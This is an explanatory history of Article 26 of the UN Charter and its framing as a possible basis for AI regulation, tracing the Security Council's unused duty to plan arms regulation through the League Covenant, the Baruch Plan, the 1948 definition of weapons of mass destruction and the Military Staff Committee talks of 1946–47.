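# Article 26 of the UN Charter: the Security Council's unused duty to plan the regulation of armaments, and whether it could apply to AI

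## What does Article 26 say, and where did it come from?

Article 26 of the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the UN, makes the Security Council responsible for drawing up plans for a system to regulate armaments. Member states gave the Council primary responsibility for international peace and security, but in eight decades it has not sent them any such plan. Two UN commissions took up the subject in the late 1940s and failed, and Costa Rica tried to revive it in 2008, but governments have otherwise mostly left the article alone. Whether a mandate this old could support limits on artificial intelligence depends first on what its drafters wrote and what they wanted from it.

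They wrote one sentence of 69 words, which makes little sense without some idea of how the Council works.

### How the Council and the Assembly decide

The Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent: China, France, Russia (which took over the Soviet seat), the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, in which every UN member has one vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. The Council originally had eleven members and needed seven votes to make a decision, according to *The Security Council*, a chapter of the United Nations' first yearbook. An amendment in force since 1965 raised the membership to fifteen and the required votes to nine.

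Article 27 contains the voting rules. Any nine votes settle a procedural question, such as where to meet. On every other matter the nine must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members", so one permanent member can veto a proposal that the other fourteen support by voting no. Under a practice that developed later, an abstention by a permanent member does not block a decision. The five permanent members also need the votes of four of the ten elected members, so seven elected members acting together can block any decision.

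The Assembly may discuss any matter within the scope of the Charter. It passes recommendations on peace and security by a two-thirds majority, and governments are free to ignore them. The Council can also make recommendations. The United Nations' *Origin and Evolution* records that delegates at San Francisco, where fifty states negotiated the final text of the Charter, understood that terms of settlement recommended by the Council would have "no obligatory effect for the parties". Unlike the Assembly, the Council can also make binding decisions, which members agree in Article 25 to accept and carry out. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, once the Council has found a threat to the peace, it can order measures that run from a trade embargo to military action. The Council submits an Article 26 plan to governments as a proposal, and it is harder to say what the plan could oblige them to do.

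### The sentence, clause by clause

Article 26 begins with its aim, to establish and maintain peace "with the least diversion for armaments of the world's human and economic resources". The Council is to plan for diverting as few people and as little money from other uses as is compatible with keeping the peace. Some early readers took the phrase further. Wright (1945), in *The Dumbarton Oaks Proposals and the League of Nations Covenant*, a study that the U.S. Senate printed a month before the San Francisco conference, argued that unless the words were "mere lip service" they implied disarmament and the end of conscription. The rest of the sentence doesn't support that reading, since it asks the Council to plan for the regulation of armaments.

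Under Article 26, the Council "shall be responsible for formulating" plans for a system to regulate armaments. About fifty years after the signing, the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, an American advocacy group, published an essay which concluded that the five permanent members were breaking international law every day that passed without a plan. That conclusion is half right. "Shall" does make planning mandatory, but the drafters set no deadline and no minimum content. A duty to formulate plans is also not a duty to agree on them, so the Council's fifteen members could work on them in good faith for years and fail. The essay also overstates what the Council must do. At one point it describes the task as "formulating…a system for the regulation of armaments", and the ellipsis omits the words "plans to be submitted to the Members", among others. The Council has to propose plans, but a system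 would exist only if governments then built one.

The drafters placed the Council's duty to plan the regulation of armaments separately from its powers to compel. Article 26 is in Chapter V, among the rules on the Council's membership and voting, and Article 24 does not include Chapter V in its list of the chapters that contain the Council's specific powers. The United Nations yearbook sorted those powers into four groups (settling disputes, enforcement, regional arrangements and certain trust territories) and described the armaments duty separately.

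Article 26 requires the Council to produce "plans" for "a system for the regulation of armaments". Regulating armaments means setting agreed rules on the kinds, numbers or uses of weapons and forces, and these rules need not abolish any of them. The Charter does not define armaments, and Article 26 does not single out any class of weapon, or any state whose weapons the system should cover first.

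The plans then go to all members of the United Nations, not only those on the Council. Wright took this to mean that each member would still have to accept or reject a plan for itself. He cited Senator Warren Austin, who read the clause the same way and had taken part in the U.S. Secretary of State's consultations before the first draft. Both men were commenting on that draft, but the words about submission to the members are almost unchanged in the Charter.

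### Articles 11 and 47

Article 11 is one of two other articles on the same subject. It says the General Assembly "may consider" general principles of cooperation for peace, "including the principles governing disarmament and the regulation of armaments", and may make recommendations about them to the members, to the Council, or to both. Article 26, by contrast, gives the Council a duty to draw up plans. Article 11 also covers disarmament, meaning the abolition of weapons or of whole classes of them, which Article 26 does not mention.

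Under the 1944 draft of the Charter, the Council might have been able to shut the Assembly out of arms regulation by working on a plan itself. The draft barred the Assembly from making recommendations on its own initiative on any matter of peace and security that the Council was dealing with, and Wright saw at once that the Council could forestall the Assembly simply by taking up the same question. The restriction in the final Charter is narrower. Article 12 bars the Assembly only from making recommendations on a particular "dispute or situation" in which the Council is exercising its functions, and a general scheme for limiting arms is hardly one. On this reading, both bodies can work on armaments at the same time. The United Nations' *Introduction* (1970) to a history of its disarmament work likewise describes the founders as giving responsibilities in the field to both the Council and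 the Assembly.

Article 47 creates the Military Staff Committee, which is to help the Council draw up its plans. The Committee advises the Council on its military needs, on the use and command of any forces at its disposal, and on "the regulation of armaments, and possible disarmament". With the word "possible", the drafters made regulation a standing part of the Committee's business and disarmament something that might come up.

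The Committee consists of the chiefs of staff of the five permanent members, or their representatives. It must invite any other UN member to take part when it cannot do its work properly without that state. At San Francisco the Philippines, with Mexico's support, proposed opening the Committee to the chiefs of staff of every member. According to the United Nations' *Origin and Evolution*, the other delegates rejected this because a small group could reach decisions on military matters, and a country whose forces were in use would have its own staff consulted anyway. Both reasons concern running a military operation, and neither is an argument against a wider membership when the Committee advises on how many weapons every country may have. The decision gave that task to the senior officers of the five powers alone.

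### From the League to Dumbarton Oaks

The idea that an international council should plan arms limits was a quarter of a century old when the UN Charter was written. It comes from the League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War founded and the UN replaced. *The League Covenant and the UN Charter* (Dorn, 2008) prints the two founding treaties in parallel columns, and the similarities are plain.

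In Article 8 of the Covenant, the League's treaty, the members recognised that peace required cutting national armaments "to the lowest point consistent with national safety" and with the enforcement of international obligations by common action. The League's Council was to draw up plans for this reduction "for the consideration and action of the several Governments", taking account of each state's geography and circumstances, and to revise them at least every ten years. Once a government adopted a plan, it could not exceed the plan's limits without the Council's agreement. Article 9 created a permanent commission to advise the Council.

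Article 26 keeps several of these features. A council formulates plans, military advisers help it, and governments decide what to do with the result. But it contains no ten-year review and no rule that a state may not exceed limits it has accepted. The Covenant's drafters also declared that private manufacture of munitions was "open to grave objections", asked the League Council to advise on how to prevent its evil effects, and committed members to exchange frank information about their armaments and about industries "adaptable to warlike purposes". The Charter's drafters put none of this into Article 26, but they did not exclude it from a plan either.

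Article 8 led to no general reduction in armaments, and its promise did some harm. The peace treaty of 1919 had limited Germany's forces. When Germany rejected those limits in 1935, its lawyers argued that its obligations had lapsed because the Allies had also bound themselves to disarm and had not done so in nearly fifteen years. Wright retold this argument in 1945 as something the new organisation should guard against.

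In the Atlantic Charter of August 1941, Roosevelt and Churchill called for nations that threatened aggression to be disarmed until there was a permanent system of general security. They offered "peace-loving" peoples only help in lightening "the crushing burden of armaments". A later U.S. State Department paper on arms limitation traced Articles 26 and 11 of the UN Charter to that phrase.

The wording took shape in 1943. The U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, Conferences at Washington and Quebec, 1943* contains a draft protocol for a provisional organisation that would, among other tasks, have set up procedures for "a general system of regulation of armaments". The State Department also published the accompanying draft declaration, in which four powers promised to act jointly to keep the peace until a permanent system existed, to set up a technical commission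 on the military problems involved, and to work for a practicable general agreement on regulating armaments after the war.

The foreign ministers of the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, with China's ambassador in Moscow, signed a version of this declaration on 30 October 1943. They had softened the promise to act jointly into a promise to consult with a view to joint action, and had dropped the technical commission. The undertaking on the regulation of armaments stayed, and the preamble now included the aim of peace "with the least diversion of the world's human and economic resources for armaments". The opening of Article 26 uses the same words in a slightly different order.

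The same four powers met at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington, between 21 August and 7 October 1944 to draft proposals for the new organisation. The Soviet delegates left before the talks with China began. The proposals combined the Moscow phrase with the League's mechanism. The Security Council, helped by a Military Staff Committee, would draw up plans for a system of arms regulation and submit them to the members. The four powers left open the major question of how the Council should vote.

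### San Francisco and the veto

Churchill, Roosevelt and Stalin settled the Security Council's voting rule at Yalta in February 1945, and the San Francisco conference went through the whole draft Charter from 25 April to 26 June. Delegates proposed about 1,200 amendments, according to the British government's *A Commentary on the Charter of the United Nations*, and considered them in twelve technical committees, where every paragraph needed a two-thirds majority.

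The armaments paragraph changed little between the proposal and the Charter. "Should have the responsibility" became "shall be responsible", and "a system of regulation" became "a system for the regulation". The United Nations account of the conference mentions no dispute about the paragraph. That account is brief, so the omission is weak evidence, but the near-identical wording also suggests there was little dispute. The delegates were focused on the veto. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2024) describes their long arguments over whether it should exist, how far it should reach and which states should hold it.

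On 22 May, delegates from other states put 23 questions about the veto to the four sponsoring powers, which had met at Dumbarton Oaks. The four replied on 7 June that Council decisions to take direct measures over disputes and threats to the peace would need the agreement of all the permanent members, while other decisions would need only a procedural vote. Taken literally, this would free an armaments plan under Article 26 from the veto, because a plan sent to governments for their consideration neither settles a dispute nor suppresses a threat.

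The reading would be unlikely to succeed. The four sponsoring powers gave only housekeeping examples of procedural matters: rules of procedure, the choice of a president, times and places of meetings, invitations to other states, and the creation of subsidiary bodies. The powers added that deciding whether a disputed question was procedural would itself need the votes of all the permanent members, so a permanent member could veto the claim that no veto applied to a plan, and then veto the plan. The conference never adopted the four powers' statement as the official interpretation of the voting rule, but it is the fullest account the sponsors gave of what they meant, and under it each permanent member can block a plan. If the examples hold, however, a permanent member cannot stop the Council from setting up a body to work on one.

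The Charter's voting rule was looser than that of the 1919 Covenant, which required unanimity and so let every state on the League's Council block a plan for reducing arms. The sponsors stressed this when they defended the veto, pointing out that they were taking a blocking power away from the smaller members and claiming no new one for themselves. Australia still tried, unsuccessfully, to remove the veto from the peaceful settlement of disputes.

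### Why "regulation" replaced "reduction"

The Covenant called for reducing armaments to the lowest point that safety allowed. Article 26 uses the broader term "regulation", which could mean cutting forces, freezing them, or letting some states keep more than others.

The Charter's enforcement machinery explains the change. If a state broke the peace, the League's Council could only recommend what forces each member should contribute. It was also slow. Japan set up a state of its own in Manchuria while the League's commission of enquiry was still investigating Japan's conduct there in 1931–32, and Wright gave this as the example of what the new Council's powers should prevent. Under Article 43 of the Charter, members undertake to make armed forces available to the Council, through agreements that fix the numbers and types of troops and how ready they must be. Article 45 adds national air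 contingents for urgent action. The Military Staff Committee was to direct these forces. A Council that might have to blockade or bomb an aggressor needed members with fleets and bombers, and in 1945 that meant chiefly the five powers with permanent seats. The sponsors defended the veto on similar grounds, arguing that states with the main responsibility for keeping the peace could not be expected to carry out a decision they had opposed on so serious a matter.

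A general pledge to disarm to the lowest point would have fit poorly with that scheme. The difference from the League is one of degree, since the Covenant's drafters had also allowed for the arms that common enforcement required. But they had treated enforcement as an exception to a promise to reduce arms, and the Charter's drafters made no such promise. Wright supposed that the new enforcement provisions were meant in part to deny any future state the excuse that Germany had used. The wording of Article 26 has the same effect, because the great powers did not promise to reduce their own arms and so no other state can claim that their failure to do so releases it from its obligations.

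One small committee of generals and admirals therefore had two conflicting jobs. It had to advise the Council on what forces the great powers should keep ready for enforcement, and help it plan limits on armaments, including those powers' own. The officers could do both only if the five powers stayed on good terms, and the drafters had no alternative plan if they did not.

The drafters of Article 26 had also been thinking of the kinds of armies, fleets and aircraft then fighting the war. On 16 July 1945, twenty days after the Charter was signed, the United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert. The project was secret, and very few of the drafters can have known about it.

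## What happened when the UN tried to carry it out, 1946–1952?

The General Assembly's first resolution, adopted in London on 24 January 1946, created the Atomic Energy Commission. It asked the commission to propose ways to exchange basic scientific information, control atomic energy so that states used it only for peaceful purposes, eliminate atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction", and safeguard states that kept the rules against states that broke them. The resolution did not cite Article 26, and eliminating weapons goes beyond the regulation that the article mentions. But the Assembly required the commission to report to the Security Council and follow its directions on security.

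The commission's twelve members were the eleven states then on the Council and Canada, which had taken part in the wartime atomic project. It decided by majority, so the other members could outvote a permanent member, but that member could veto the result once it reached the Council.

### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

The commission first met on 14 June 1946 at Hunter College in New York. There, Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as the American delegate, presented what is now known as the Baruch Plan. Most of it came from a report that a panel of State Department advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, had finished in March.

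The panel had started from the fact that the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, and that a reactor that makes electricity also makes plutonium. If governments ran such plants and foreign inspectors only visited them, the inspectors would have to catch governments diverting material from lawful use. The panel therefore proposed that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mining onwards, and license the harmless ones to national bodies. A government that mined its own uranium would then be breaking the rules, and nobody would need to prove what the uranium was for.

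Baruch kept the authority and added guaranteed penalties for states that broke the rules. The permanent members would give up their veto in such cases, so that none of them could block action against itself. Once the control system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge. The transition would happen in stages, but Baruch did not say how long each would last. In mid-1946 the United States had about nine bombs, and no other state had any.

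Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. States would first sign a convention never to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy all existing ones within three months of the convention taking effect. Talks on control could follow. He rejected any change to the veto.

Each order of steps put the greater risk on the other country. Under the American order, the Soviet Union would have to open its mines, plants and territory to foreign officials while the United States still had its bombs, and a Western majority in the new authority could decide when a stage was complete. Under the Soviet order, the United States would have to destroy its bombs within three months, before anyone could check whether another government was building some. Each government had reason to distrust the other. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, five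 months before the commission was created. The United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini atoll in July 1946, within six weeks of Baruch's speech, and in August Truman signed a law that stopped his officials from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain.

The scientists on the UN Atomic Energy Commission agreed on more than the diplomats did. In September 1946 its scientific committee, including the Soviet member, reported that it knew of no scientific reason why effective control of atomic energy should be impossible. On 30 December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

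### Resolutions 41(I) and 18

By then the Soviet Union had widened the subject by asking the General Assembly, in October 1946, to call for a general reduction of armaments. Other delegations answered with their own drafts. The drafting history is in a committee report, the UN General Assembly's *Principles Governing the General Regulation and Reduction of Armaments* (1946). The committee took up the subject on 2 December, and two days later the head of the Soviet delegation, Vyacheslav Molotov, accepted an American draft as the basis for discussion. A sub-committee of twenty states and a smaller drafting group reconciled the texts, and the full committee adopted the result by acclamation on 13 December. The General Assembly passed it without a vote the next day, as resolution 41(I).

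Delegates agreed in less than two weeks because they gave each side what it wanted and did not decide the order of the measures. The Soviet Union got a call to prohibit atomic weapons and reduce national forces. The United States got "practical and effective safeguards", including inspection, and a condition that all participants observe the limits, so that no state would disarm alone. The Assembly asked the Council to work out practical measures "according to their priority" but did not say what the priority was.

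Resolution 41(I) also comes closest to explaining how Article 26 would work in practice. The Council formulates plans, and the Secretary-General sends them to the members to consider at a special session of the Assembly. The Assembly approves treaties or conventions, which then go to the signatory states for ratification "in accordance with Article 26 of the Charter". On this reading, a plan is a step towards a treaty, and a state that does not ratify the treaty is not bound by it. Wright and Senator Austin read the 1944 draft in a similar way.

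The Assembly wanted international control of atomic energy "and other modern scientific discoveries and technical developments", so that states would use them only for peaceful purposes. It also wanted to eliminate weapons that states could adapt to mass destruction "now and in the future". The control bodies were to work within the framework of the Security Council but take their powers from the conventions that set them up. Molotov conceded to the committee that the veto would not apply to their daily work, but he did not extend this concession to punishment.

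On the same day, the Assembly voted by a large majority, over Soviet opposition, to ask the Council to determine what information governments should have to supply about their forces. Two years later, this question became the main dispute over conventional arms.

The Council formally accepted resolution 41(I) on 9 January 1947. Five weeks later, the UN Security Council's *Resolution of 13 February 1947* (1947), known as resolution 18, created the Commission for Conventional Armaments by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union, which wanted atomic and conventional arms handled together, abstained. The commission had the same members as the Council and was given three months to propose a general regulation and reduction of armaments and armed forces, with safeguards. Its mandate excluded everything within the competence of the Atomic Energy Commission.

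The Council thus gave the drafting to government delegates rather than the Military Staff Committee, though the new commission could suggest studies for the Committee. The Committee's urgent task under resolution 18 was to recommend principles for a UN armed force, but its members also failed to agree on these.

The commission first met on 24 March, and its three months to submit proposals ended on 13 May. The Council did not approve the commission's plan of work until 8 July, eight weeks later.

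The order of the six items in that plan mattered. The commission would first decide which armaments fell within its remit, then settle general principles, then design an international system of control to provide safeguards. Only after that would it write practical proposals for regulating and reducing armaments. Finally, it would extend the scheme to states outside the UN and report to the Council. The commission completed the first two items and was still on the third when its work broke down.

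### The atomic talks stall

In June 1947 Gromyko proposed an international commission that would inspect atomic mines and plants at intervals and could investigate further if it suspected a violation. Governments would go on owning and running the mines and plants. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Index to the Three Reports of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1949) lists the rival bodies separately, as the "atomic development authority" of the American proposal, the "international control agency" of the majority and the "international control commission" of the Soviet Union. Unlike the Soviet commission, the authority and the agency would have managed dangerous plants themselves.

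The majority had also written detailed rules for searching a country from the air. The *Index* distinguishes routine flights over areas known to contain the raw materials, spot flights, and flights justified by suspicion of secret work. The flights made technical sense because the obvious way to evade the rules was to hide a mine or plant. But the photographs would also have helped anyone choosing bombing targets, and only the United States had atomic bombs.

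In May 1948 the majority on the Atomic Energy Commission reported an impasse and recommended that the commission suspend its work. On 22 June the United States asked the Security Council to approve the commission's three reports, and the Soviet Union vetoed the draft. In the Council debate, Dmitri Manuilsky of the Ukrainian Soviet republic, which had its own UN seat, protested that suspension was "designed to wreck" the Assembly's resolutions. Another Soviet statement in that year's UN records described the atomic work as part of the general plan adopted in December 1946. Moscow saw resolution 41(I) as a single bargain and believed the West had stopped work on the half that concerned American weapons.

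After the veto, the UN Security Council fell back on its *Resolution of 22 June 1948* (1948), which directed the Secretary-General to send all three reports to the Assembly and the member states. This is the closest the Council has come to doing what Article 26 requires. Members received a detailed plan for controlling a class of weapons, but the Council had not formulated it and could not recommend it.

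That autumn the Soviet Union made a limited concession on the order of steps, proposing that states sign two conventions together, one on prohibition and one on control, and bring both into force on the same day. The majority refused, because a control convention could be in force before any inspector had started work, and because it still thought occasional inspection of nationally owned plants too weak. On 4 November the UN General Assembly expressed "deep concern" at the impasse and asked the five permanent members and Canada, which had sponsored the resolution that created the commission, to consult each other.

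### The 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction

The Commission for Conventional Armaments had meanwhile been working out what it was allowed to discuss. Atomic weapons belonged to the other commission, and so did other weapons adaptable to mass destruction, but nobody had said which those were. At its thirteenth meeting, on 12 August 1948, the UN Commission for Conventional Armaments (1948) adopted two resolutions. In the first it claimed all armaments and armed forces except atomic weapons and weapons of mass destruction, and it said what it meant by the exception. Zaleski (2011), in *New Types and Systems of WMD*, a paper by a former secretary of the disarmament conference in Geneva, quotes the wording. The commission said that the definition should include:

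- "atomic explosive weapons";
- "radioactive material weapons";
- "lethal chemical and biological weapons";
- any weapon "developed in the future" that has "characteristics comparable in destructive effect" to those of an atomic bomb or of anything else on the list.

Radioactive material is listed separately because a state could scatter it to poison an area without an explosion. The word "lethal" excludes chemical agents meant only to incapacitate, such as tear gas. Under the clause on future weapons, a weapon qualifies by its destructive effect, even if it works on a scientific principle unknown in 1948. The effect can be comparable to that of any weapon on the list, so a new weapon need not match an atomic bomb if it can do what nerve gas or a lethal germ does. Whether AI could ever meet that test is a separate question.

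The commission wrote the definition to show which weapons fell outside its remit, and it did not ban these weapons or propose limits on them. Zaleski finds it odd that a body for conventional arms wrote the definition at all. The definition had less authority than its later fame suggests, because the commission adopted it by majority, over Soviet opposition, and the Council never approved it.

Governments kept using it anyway. *New weapons of mass destruction* (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 1979) repeated the wording three decades later as the UN's starting point for the subject. By then the clause on future weapons had caused its own dispute. In 1975 the Soviet Union asked the General Assembly to ban all new types of weapons of mass destruction, but its draft agreement did not define them. The following year it suggested some examples: rays that affect the blood, infrasound that damages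 internal organs, and genetic weapons that interfere with heredity. Western states replied that a ban on unspecified future weapons could not work, and that governments should deal with each new weapon as it appeared. The United States wanted agreements with a definite scope and verifiable compliance.

In 1978 the Assembly's special session on disarmament reached a compromise. States would aim for a general prohibition, could conclude agreements on particular weapons that someone identified, and would keep the question under review. No one identified any such weapons, and in 1981 experts from several governments told a working group in Geneva that they had no new ones to report. In 1980 the Netherlands had argued that a treaty on radiological weapons should leave out particle beams because the 1948 definition did not cover them. So the clause gave states a way to recognise a new weapon of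 mass destruction but did not oblige them to act when they recognised one.

### The 1948 principles

The commission's second resolution of 12 August laid down general principles for any system of regulation. The system should be open to every state and must from the start include all those with substantial military resources. The commission cited Article 26 in requiring that the system limit forces to what states needed to keep the peace and meet their Charter obligations. Safeguards must detect violations promptly without unduly interfering in a country's economy, and there must be effective action against violators.

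The principle on timing caused the trouble. The majority held that states could put such a system into effect only "in an atmosphere of international confidence and security". Its examples of what would create that atmosphere were agreements on UN forces, international control of atomic energy, and peace settlements with Germany and Japan. All three were deadlocked or had not begun. The majority added that a first round of limits might build enough confidence for a second, but this did not help start the first.

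Western governments had reason to want these conditions. They had cut their armies sharply since 1945, Soviet troops occupied much of eastern Europe, and by August 1948 Stalin was blockading West Berlin. But under Article 26 the Council is to plan the regulation of armaments as a means of establishing peace, and the majority had made much of that peace a condition for starting. The Soviet Union objected that the conditions were a pretext for doing nothing, and in practice they had that effect.

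### A census or a cut of one-third

In September 1948 the Soviet Union proposed a simpler plan to the General Assembly. The five permanent members would cut their land, naval and air forces by one-third within a year, and states would prohibit atomic weapons. A later version, in the UN committee records, added an international control body within the framework of the Security Council. The permanent members would give this body full official data on their armaments and forces.

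Whether a cut by a fixed fraction is fair depends on what each state counts as its starting point. Suppose two states each declare three million men and promise to cut to two million. The first is telling the truth, but the second has four and a half million. It discharges one million, reports two million and keeps three and a half. Both appear to have complied, but the dishonest state, which began with one and a half times as many men as the other, now has nearly twice as many. An equal fraction also preserves the ratio between honest states, so the Soviet Union would have kept any lead it had in land forces, while the ban would have eliminated the one large American advantage.

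Western governments wanted to count existing forces before reducing them. In resolution 192(III) of 19 November 1948, the Assembly declined to order the cut. It hoped instead that the Commission for Conventional Armaments would give priority to a census, in which an international body would receive, check and publish full information on each member's forces and conventional arms. The UN Security Council passed the resolution on to the commission on 10 February 1949, with nine votes in favour and the Soviet Union and Ukraine abstaining. Two days earlier, the Soviet delegation had submitted its own proposal to the Council, which would have added atomic weapons to the commission's work.

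France wrote the census scheme, and the commission adopted it on 1 August 1949. The best statement of the case for it is in the official record of the UN Security Council's *451st Meeting* (1949), held on 14 October, where the French delegate, Jean Chauvel, answered an attack by Yakov Malik of the Soviet Union. Chauvel conceded that the Soviet Union had offered to supply information, but objected that nobody would verify it before the reductions began. If some declarations were false, he argued, disarmament would work "to the particular advantage of the dishonest". Malik said that the French had separated the census from any reduction, but Chauvel pointed to the agreed plan of work, in which safeguards came third and reductions fourth.

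Malik also accused France of splitting conventional arms from atomic ones. Chauvel's answer to this was weaker. He said that the Assembly had made the division and that an Assembly's law is the law of the majority, which was true but did not answer the accusation. A census of men, tanks and aircraft would disclose the Soviet Union's main strength, while information on American bombs would have to wait for an atomic agreement that nobody expected. Chauvel did say that the Council should coordinate the two commissions and that France could not imagine limits on conventional arms without atomic control and a ban on atomic weapons, but he offered no date for either.

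Western governments at the time commonly put the Soviet armed forces at four million men or more. In 1960, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said the figure for 1948 had been just under 2.9 million. If he was right, a verified census would have calmed Western fears but exposed Soviet weakness, which gave the West a good reason to want one and the Soviet Union a good reason to refuse.

Malik complained that the commission had not reported on its work. Chauvel replied sharply that in August 1948 the members had settled the text of the report on the commission's first year, and that the Soviet representative had withheld his agreement to sending it until 1 August 1949.

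### The vetoes of October 1949

On 11 October 1949 the United States proposed that the Council approve the commission's resolutions of August 1948, with the definition and the principles. Nine members voted in favour, but the Soviet Union vetoed the draft. The members then adopted the UN Security Council's *Resolution of 11 October 1949* (1949), which only sent the papers to the Assembly. On 18 October the Soviet Union vetoed a draft approving the French census proposals and a second French text on information about atomic weapons. A Soviet counter-proposal, under which states would have declared atomic and conventional arms together, did not win enough votes. The UN Security Council's *Resolution of 18 October 1949* (1949), adopted by nine votes to none with the Soviet Union and Ukraine abstaining, asked the Secretary-General to forward the proposals and the records of the debate.

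These votes are the best evidence on whether a permanent member can veto an armaments plan. The members treated approval of the commission's proposals as a substantive decision, so the Soviet vote was enough to defeat the proposals. The votes to create the commission and to forward its papers had both passed, but the Soviet Union abstained each time, so they do not prove that a permanent member could not have vetoed those steps.

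The Assembly endorsed the census scheme in December, but the Soviet Union continued to reject it. By then part of the reason for the American order of steps had disappeared, because the Soviet Union had exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August. Truman had announced the explosion on 23 September, less than three weeks before the first of the October vetoes.

### Trust and design

Some of these disagreements, most clearly the one over ownership and inspection, concerned how to build a system, and better drafting might have narrowed them. The State Department's panel had a serious technical argument that inspectors could not police nationally owned plants. Since the 1960s, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors have checked such plants in many countries, so the Soviet idea of inspection was more workable than the majority believed. But the agency's inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme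 in the 1980s, so the majority was not entirely wrong. The number of commissions and the content of the census were also questions of design. In a single negotiation, the two sides could have bargained over Soviet divisions and American bombs together, which were what each most wanted the other to give up.

Baruch's proposal to remove the veto on punishing treaty violations mattered less than its fame suggests. If the United States or the Soviet Union had broken an atomic treaty, the only serious sanction would have been a major war, and no voting rule could have made that an easy choice. Dean Acheson, then the second-ranking official in the State Department, had doubted for this reason that Baruch should raise the issue at all. By raising it, Baruch gave the Soviet Union a constitutional objection that it could make without discussing inspection.

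The dispute over the order of steps, by contrast, was about trust. Both governments had accepted in resolution 41(I) that prohibition and inspection should eventually exist together, but they could not agree on who would be exposed during the transition. The Soviet Union's offer to start both conventions on the same day resolved this disagreement formally but not in practice. The commission's principle that confidence had to come before limits reflected the same distrust.

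The design of a scheme also determined whom governments had to trust, and their distrust limited which designs they would accept. Governments had to rely more on their rivals' declarations when a scheme left more in national hands, and more on whoever controlled the international authority when it transferred more there. The Soviet Union lost nearly every vote in both commissions and could expect to be outvoted in the authority too. Small, reversible exchanges would have required less trust of either kind, but governments in these years negotiated over comprehensive schemes, and neither side made a modest first step central to its policy.

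### The end of the two commissions

In January 1950 the Soviet Union began to boycott UN bodies in which the defeated Nationalist government still held China's seat. Its delegates left the six-power atomic talks that month and the Commission for Conventional Armaments in April, two months before the Korean War began. The remaining members went on discussing safeguards without the Soviet Union, the state they most wanted to inspect.

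Truman proposed in October 1950 that the UN merge the two commissions. According to a draft in the United Nations records for 1951, comprehensive and coordinated plans should make it possible to reduce all armaments and control atomic energy together, and the time had come to combine the commissions' work. The Soviet Union had called for treating the two subjects together since 1947, and the Western powers now accepted this, two years after losing their atomic monopoly.

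In resolution 502(VI), of 11 January 1952, the Assembly created a single Disarmament Commission to prepare proposals for a draft treaty covering all armed forces and all armaments. It kept disclosure and verification as the indispensable first step instead of accepting the Soviet order of steps. It also kept the majority's atomic scheme as the basis of work until someone devised a better one. The Soviet Union voted against the resolution. The Assembly placed the commission under the Security Council and gave it the same membership as the old atomic commission, but wrote its terms of reference itself.

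In the same resolution the Assembly dissolved the Atomic Energy Commission, which it had created, and recommended that the Council dissolve the Commission for Conventional Armaments. The Council had given that commission three months to make its proposals, and dissolved it almost five years later, on 30 January 1952.

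## What became of the Military Staff Committee?

Article 26 names the Military Staff Committee as the body that helps the Security Council plan the regulation of armaments, and the Council still had it after dissolving its commission on conventional arms in 1952. The committee was as old as the UN's atomic commission, outlived it, and still meets in New York. Its officers were supposed to direct the Council's forces and advise on arms limits. They spent their first two and a half years trying to agree on the forces and failed, and there is no sign that they ever took up arms limits.

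### Troops for the Council

The Council created the Committee with its first resolution, in January 1946, and the officers first met in London early in February. On 16 February the Council told them to start by studying Article 43 of the Charter from a military point of view. In that article, members promise to supply forces, facilities and rights of passage, but the promise has little practical effect until a government signs and ratifies a special agreement with the Council. Without such agreements, the Council could order military action but had no troops of its own to send.

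By August 1946 the Committee had drafted a statute and rules of procedure for itself. It still works under both, though they are officially drafts. Its work on the armed forces went more slowly, and in February 1947 the Council gave it until 30 April to recommend basic principles for them.

The officers met the deadline with a text of 41 articles. *Article 43*, a chapter of the UN's published record of how its organs have applied the Charter, prints each one with the five delegations' positions. All five accepted 25 articles. The Soviet delegation accepted two more, on the overall strength of the force, on condition that the others agreed to its formula for national contributions. The delegations split on the remaining 14.

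The agreed articles describe a force of the best-trained units from national armies, navies and air forces. The permanent members would supply most of it at first, and the Council would not press any government to enlarge its forces to contribute. Each contingent would stay under national command until the Council called on it. The Committee would then take over strategic direction, but officers from each country would still command their own troops and could consult their capital on any matter.

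### Size, balance and bases

The permanent members disagreed mainly over what each should contribute. China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States wanted the five contributions to be "comparable" overall, though they could "differ widely" in their land, sea and air components. The Soviet Union wanted them equal in total strength and composition, with exceptions only by special decision of the Council.

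Under the majority's text, the United States could have supplied mostly ships and bombers and the Soviet Union mostly infantry. Under the Soviet text, each contingent would have had the same number of divisions, ships and aircraft, so the member with the fewest of any type would have set the limit for all five. Neither the Soviet Union nor China had an aircraft carrier in 1947, so a strictly equal force would have had no carriers unless the Council voted for an exception, which any permanent member could veto. Equal contingents made poor military sense, but the Soviet Union had a political reason to want them. In a comparable force, most of the ships and long-range aircraft would have been American or British, and the Western powers could have acted far from home when the Soviet Union could not.

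The members also disagreed about the size of the force. When the Council asked for provisional estimates in June 1947, the United States proposed twenty divisions and 3,800 aircraft, while the Soviet Union proposed twelve divisions and 1,200 aircraft.

China, the United Kingdom and the United States would have let each government base its contingent, when the Council was not using it, anywhere the government had a legal right of access, including American and British bases overseas. The Soviet Union wanted contingents to stay within their own countries' frontiers, except on the territory of the defeated enemy states, an exception that covered Soviet troops in Germany. France proposed a list of permitted places. The Soviet delegation also refused any mention of bases among the facilities that members would provide, and rejected an article on spreading the force geographically so that it could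 act quickly anywhere.

The two sides also wanted different rules for bringing troops home after an operation. The majority's text called for withdrawal "as soon as possible", on dates that the Council would set. The Soviet text required it within thirty to ninety days unless the Council decided otherwise. Under the majority's text, a permanent member could have kept its troops abroad by vetoing the decision on dates, while under the Soviet text it would have needed the Council's agreement to stay longer.

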